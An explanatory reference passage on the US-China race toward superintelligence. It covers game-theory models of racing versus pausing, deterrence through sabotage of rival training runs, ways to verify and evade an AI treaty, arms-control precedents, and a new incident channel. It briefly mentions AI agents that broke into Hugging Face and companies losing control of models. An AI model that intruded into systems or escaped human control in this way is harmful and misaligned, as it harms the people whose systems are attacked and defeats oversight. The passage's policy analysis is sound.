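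For AI, the evidence is mostly what leaders say. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. President Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Both countries could also want the lead for money or security, so these statements show only that they expect people to admire it.

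A desire for status would make an agreement harder to reach, because only one country can be first. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead, and China would be agreeing to remain second. But countries can win prestige in other ways. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in 1963. If both governments want admiration, signing a treaty might bring some to each, but they could not both succeed if each wanted control over the other.

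### The case for a lead

The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected the idea. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if China got ahead.

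People who are more worried about AI also argue for a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country far enough ahead could use part of its lead to get safety right. A country two years ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first, but one two months ahead could not. Amodei adds that China is more likely to accept a slowdown if democracies negotiate from strength, so he wants to keep the restrictions on chips while seeking an agreement.

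This argument depends on the leader being willing to give up some of its lead, because otherwise the lead provides no extra time for safety. Bessent treats the lead as something to preserve, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### How China responded

Amodei's call did not persuade the Chinese government that he wanted to make both countries safer. Asked about it two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo wanted all countries to develop AI together and did not say whether China would slow down.

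*Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, was harsher. Its editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused him of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate afterwards. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures the editorial objected to: banning sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines, pursuing companies that distil American models, and tightening security to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The editorial also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

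The state newspaper's complaint about the order of events is reasonable, even though the paper has obvious reasons to make an American plan look hostile. A government has little reason to wait for talks if it expects to fall further behind in the meantime.

Some Chinese officials also worry about safety. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to move faster on a system to manage AI's security risks. Chinese researchers describe pressures much like those in American companies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him within a year at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same AI without him. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best models cheaply with everyone. Amodei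 and Liu each have a reason to keep building because each fears a lead by the other's country.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main reason to race for superintelligence is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm every rival, a rival that saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack first. Getting close to superintelligence therefore becomes more dangerous as the advantage it would give increases.

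*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, expresses doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, coming second would be less terrible, and each side would have less reason to take risks to avoid it.

Given these arguments, supporters of racing face a dilemma. Rivals will fight to stop a country from gaining an overwhelming advantage, but a smaller advantage may not be worth the danger. Supporters can reply that AI might bring a large but not overwhelming advantage, gained too gradually to provoke an attack. This is plausible and would resemble ordinary competition between great powers, but it is a much weaker reason to risk a catastrophe than the claim that the winner of the race would gain everything.

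*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) models when a state would prefer to pause. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − W, and both lose C if there is a disaster. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while one that wins after pausing has none. If the states are equally capable, each has an even chance of winning when both race or both pause. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

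Suppose W is 1, so that second place is worth nothing. If both pause, each expects 0.5. If one races instead, it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This stays above 0.5 until C reaches about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state will pause only if C is at least about 8.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9.

The results depend heavily on what a government believes. In the last row of the table, the government believes that racing is less dangerous but gives the same advantage in speed.

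| What the state believes | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, second place worth nothing | C of 1.6 or more | C of 8.9 or more |
| 15% risk, second place worth 0.3 | C of 0.8 or more | C of 5.9 or more |
| 5% risk, second place worth nothing | C of 6.8 or more | C of 32 or more |

Promising to share the benefits of AI with the loser of the race makes restraint easier, but changing a leader's mind about the danger matters more. The paper cites opinion polls, expert statements and government summits, mostly from 2023 to 2025, as evidence that people increasingly take the danger seriously. Trump's beliefs matter more than most people's, and he was still calling the fears exaggerated in September 2026.

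When one state is far ahead, the weaker one may race even if the leader pauses. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. The leader does best by pausing even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state does best by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A bigger American lead could therefore make the United States more careful and China less so.

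The model probably overstates the prospects for a pause, because it assumes that one of the states will later build superintelligence safely. If a moratorium meant that nobody ever built it, and both states valued that outcome at 0, C would have to reach about 5.7 before either would keep to the moratorium. The model also treats each country as a single actor, as the paper acknowledges. An American president has to think about elections every two years, and a disaster that might be ten years away may count for little.

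### Restraint by threat

Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed restraint that doesn't depend on trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to get a decisive lead in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The three think something like this already exists, because data centres are large and hard to defend.

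The threat of sabotage can deter a developer from racing even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table near the start of this reference, a developer gets 3 when both sides hold back and 5 when it races alone. Suppose that if it races, its rival will sabotage it with probability q, leaving it with −1. Racing is then worth 5(1 − q) − q, or 5 − 6q, on average. This is less than 3 when q is above one-third, so holding back is better. The developer has to believe that its rival is able and willing to attack, but it doesn't have to trust the rival's good intentions.

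Under nuclear deterrence, a country can wait until it is sure it has been attacked, because it can still retaliate afterwards. But sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is too powerful to stop, so a government would have to use incomplete information to judge how close its rival was to that point, and it might attack too early. It might also bluff, since bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war.

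Two states that rely on threats of sabotage each have a reason to hide or fortify their data centres, because revealing the locations would give the other a list of targets. If they trusted each other's inspectors, both would gain by revealing them. But a state that protected its data centres from sabotage would weaken the deterrent, and its rival might think it was preparing to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres away from cities and agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack. These steps would make sabotage less deadly, but they require some of the cooperation that deterrence was meant to replace.

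### What inspectors could see

Any agreement would be easier to keep if each side could check on the other. Some parts of AI development are easy to see from outside, because they need large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that only a few factories can make.

| What a treaty might limit | What inspectors could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory records and serial numbers | Smuggle them or make its own in secret |
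| Large data centres | Satellite images, power lines and cooling equipment | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Large training runs | Logs from a random sample of chips | Disguise training as work for customers |
| AI that helps to build better AI | What the models are doing, if inspectors may read the records | Use chips that nobody has declared |
| Better algorithms | Very little | Let a small team work on them anywhere |

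Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, worked out in 2023 how inspectors could check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and test whether the snapshots matched the training the developer had reported.

Inspectors could check a fairly small sample of chips. If 1% of the declared chips were doing secret training, checking 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. This works only for chips that inspectors know about. Counting chips is easier while a few foreign companies make nearly all the best ones, so American restrictions may hurt verification in the long run by pushing China to build its own factories.

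Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a treaty that caps computing power. If they halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that needed eight times as much computing power when the treaty began. The two countries would have to keep lowering the cap, and they might disagree about how fast algorithms were improving.

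Work inside a company is also hard to check from outside, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to do AI research. Evaluators embedded in the company could tell the difference, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the access an employee has to its best laboratory. A secret lead also becomes more tempting the longer it stays hidden, as the formal models showed.

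### Missiles and germs

Arms control has worked best for things that rivals could count. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests, in 1963, banned them in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them within four years while each other's inspectors watched.

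The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating as well, until he visited their old sites and found that their weapons programme had stopped.

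Diplomats later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheating and would expose drug companies' trade secrets. AI companies could object to inspections for the same reasons.

Verifying limits on AI would be partly like verifying limits on missiles and partly like verifying limits on biological weapons. Inspectors could count large data centres much as they counted missile sites. But a data centre that runs a chatbot can also train a dangerous model, just as a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Limits on chips and large training runs therefore seem a more realistic first step than a ban on certain kinds of research. They would leave some of the danger uncovered, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did by allowing underground nuclear tests.

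A treaty can end even if its inspections work well. The missile treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Inspectors can give a state time to respond to cheating but can't make the other side stop.

### The incident channel

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on building AI, but in 2026 they began to talk about its dangers. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead it. Their teams held the first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

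When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

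A channel like this could prevent a misunderstanding. If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered an attack. A quick, honest explanation could stop them from retaliating. The more the two countries rely on threats of sabotage, the more they will need a way to explain accidents.

The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that they would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents.

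A hotline between the two governments also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1963 is a more encouraging precedent, since they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had been negotiating about tests for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

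In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could help even if the countries don't trust each other, because a safer Chinese model is also less likely to harm Americans. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two countries planned to hold the next session of their AI dialogue on 27 November.

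Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no military limits in its account. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

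Neither promise slows the race. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI. On the same trip, however, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

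The incident channel could still make later agreements easier. To use it, each government would need to know when its own companies lose control of a model and have technical staff who can explain to the other side what happened. Inspections under an AI treaty would require much of the same information and many of the same people.
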